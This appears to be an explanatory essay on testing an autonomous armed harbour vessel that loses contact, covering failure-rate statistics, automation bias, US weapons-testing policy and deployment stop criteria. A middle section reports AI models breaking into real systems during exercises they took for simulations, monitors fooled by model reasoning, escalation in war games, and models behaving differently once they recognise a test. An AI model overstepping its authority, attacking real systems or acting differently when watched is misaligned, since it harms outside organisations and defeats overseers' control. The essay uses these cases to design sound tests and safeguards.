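Suppose A1 goes through 300 simulated outages without once acting outside its authority. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Testers find the highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

They can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that A1 fails in less than about 1 per cent of outages. A port with 200 outages a year could still average nearly two failures a year. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

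| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 8 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | More than 2 years |

A force can't reach the lower rows with live trials of one vessel. Bench tests can run in parallel, but their results apply at sea only to the extent that the bench reproduces conditions there.

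It is also hard to make test runs independent. Suppose testers make ten runs a day for 30 days, and each day's weather and traffic largely determine the results. The 300 runs may then provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs would, which raises the limit from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

The figure is even less reliable against an enemy who adapts, because it is an average over the conditions that the testers chose. Suppose A1 always misreads its orders under one jamming rhythm that makes up 0.5 per cent of the test conditions. The chance that 300 random trials all miss that rhythm is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. An enemy who discovers the rhythm can use it in every attack, raising A1's failure rate to 100 per cent.

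The test programme therefore needs a team that tries to make A1 fail, with access to its design and time to learn from each attempt. If the team doesn't succeed, that result can't be converted into a failure rate, because a better team might have succeeded. But the team looks for the weaknesses a clever enemy would look for, and each one it finds becomes a test that every later version has to pass.

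### Bringing an officer back into the picture

Control after an outage also depends on the officer who resumes it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people solve navigation problems with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had left the work to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Those who had kept part of the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the shift from active to passive work.

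In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) measured the delay in a driving simulator. After the automation switched off, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, and did better when they could predict the handover. Those drivers had one vehicle and could see the road, whereas the harbour officer has five vessels and has seen nothing from them for 40 minutes, so three minutes may be optimistic. Officers could stay more alert by plotting where each vessel and known contact has probably gone during the outage, but someone would need to test whether confident guesses slow their response to the real data.

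An officer with an accurate display may still accept bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one from memory. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their minds in most cases, and accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

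Designers sometimes suggest that officers should commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. The participants did this and still deferred to the machine. However, they did not get a second look at the marked image, whereas a harbour officer could review the video. They were also not trained officers, but the trained Patriot crew in 2003 accepted a false label too.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If that pattern holds for officers, a one-day introduction to A1's software could make them worse at supervising it.

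Time pressure makes checking harder. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this danger at a September hearing in Washington. For the harbour guard, testers should restore the link while several attack boats are approaching and some labels are deliberately wrong. They should then compare how often officers approve wrong labels with how often they approve right ones. If the rates are the same, the officers are not distinguishing between them, and their review only delays the attack.

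### Language models and false premises

A designer might use a language model to revise A1's plans when its orders no longer fit the situation, though A1 doesn't need one to steer or recognise boats. The US military already uses language models to analyse data and help identify likely targets, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Researchers have tested these models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), models played eight countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts at times, in patterns that were hard to predict. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put three newer models through 21 nuclear crisis games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games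 but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline.

These models were playing national leaders, so the rates don't apply to a guard boat. The deadline effect is more relevant because a lease sets a deadline. A planning model that can read the lease's expiry time might favour firing at 10:29 over losing the chance at 10:30. Testers should run the same scenario with different amounts of time left on the lease, and designers could give the expiry time only to the firing controller, not the planner.

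In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of how its models came to break into real systems during exercises they had been told were offline simulations. Their task was to find hidden data in a fictional company's computers. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

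Researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also replayed one decision with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88 per cent of its replies, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time.

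An explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every run, although in 22 per cent of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder of which systems the model could touch stopped the plan in 90 per cent of runs when the decision came immediately afterwards, but in only 40 per cent when the model took three more turns first.

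In another incident, an internal research model was attacking its assigned machine when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, cutting off contact. The model searched for it, concluded that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into other organisations' systems. When researchers reran the episode with a permitted way to end a task that had become impossible, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the machine was gone.

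Several of these findings apply to a disconnected vessel that uses a language model. Its planner could interpret every new sighting to fit the 10:00 report that the approaches were clear. Testers can check for this by giving each observation to a fresh copy of the planner without the mission's history and comparing the answers. The finding that a reminder's effect fades is a strong reason to enforce limits in the firing controller, where later activity can't weaken them. "Hold fire and record the reason" also has to be an acceptable way to finish the mission.

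A monitor that reads the planner's explanations isn't enough. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. On A1, an independent monitor should check the sensors and the fire command, and investigators shouldn't treat the planner's stated reason as proof of why it acted.

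The differences are large, though. The models were instructed to carry out cyberattacks, worked for between 10 and 34 hours, and ran without their usual safeguards. They ignored information they had access to, whereas A1 would have no access to the information it was missing. The most effective remedy was an explicit correction, which jamming would block. An image classifier also doesn't use reasoning to dismiss evidence, so its mistakes need different tests. Many replays started partway through an incident, so the models may have been continuing behaviour already under way.

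Anthropic's release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. The equivalent for A1 is an outage in which boats keep coming but A1 has no valid permission to engage them. In a simulated replication, two newer models took severely harmful action in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't establish what they would do in a real case. The same doubt applies to a planner that behaves well because it recognises a test range.

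### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. It does not prescribe a separate test for lost communications links or a numerical pass mark, but it has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

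Its rules for software updates suit the harbour guard well. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must identify any new "operating state", or condition the system can be in. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) can require extra tests of that state. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need testing again. An update that let A1 return from "Cut off" to "Connected" without an officer's approval would make such a change.

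Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI. Reprogramming helps between outages but can't correct a vessel whose communications are already jammed. Testing is still required when the senior review is waived for urgent need.

A defence official told NOTUS that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Testers could check that claim for any weapon by cutting its communications link and recording what it does next.

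### Faster fielding and fewer testers

DOT&E's independence matters because the people who build and buy a weapon usually want it to pass its tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Legis1's summary of the review reports that the changes weakened the office and affected its oversight of 173 weapon programmes.

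Fast-track projects get less of this scrutiny. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active projects on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual steps. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that oversight.

Most of these findings concern weapons in general. Few official test results for armed vessels that have lost contact are public, which makes it hard for an ally to judge what it is joining. On AI specifically, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by congressional auditors in which officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines.

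The argument for speed is that an untested defence may be better than none, because each month of testing can also lead to deaths if attack boats are already reaching the quays. Hegseth issued a directive in October to hasten work on counter-drone weapons, and a spokesperson for the responsible task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A further memo is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

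Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, is less worried than some critics about the order to revise it. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, but they can act on that best when they can see the failure, and a lost-link fault may stay hidden until the first serious jamming.

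In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff who focus on civilian harm during development and testing, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of AI safety tests with Congress.

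Skipping early work doesn't necessarily save time. GAO found that nine programmes had entered the middle tier with several immature technologies and made limited progress in maturing them, which could delay useful weapons. In December 2025, GAO recommended practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and using digital copies of a system, and found that Pentagon policy for major programmes largely omitted these practices.

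For the harbour guard, bench tests and model checking should be the last tests to be cut, because they can run overnight on every new version. A commander short of time could run fewer live trials and accept a higher limit on the failure rate, as long as the approval states that limit. The vessels could also start by watching and obstructing while weapons tests continue.

### Signs that should stop deployment

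Any one of these signs should keep the vessels from sailing with permission to fire when out of contact:

- A vessel acted outside its retained authority in a test, and engineers can't explain why or reproduce the fault.
- A revoked permission still worked after the lease and its stated allowances had run out.
- A lost, late or repeated message gave a vessel a permission it did not already hold.
- A vessel regained its authority to fire when the link returned, without an officer's approval.
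- A planted conflict about civilians vanished when the logs merged, or no officer noticed it.
- Officers approved planted false targets about as often as real ones, or could not say which vessels were armed.
- The vessel behaved differently when its software had signs that it was in a test.
- The two nations have tested their vessels only separately, or one has changed its software since the joint trials.
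- The expected jamming, traffic or type of attack boat lies outside the conditions that the testers covered.
- Everyone who reviewed the results answers to the person who wants the vessels to sail.
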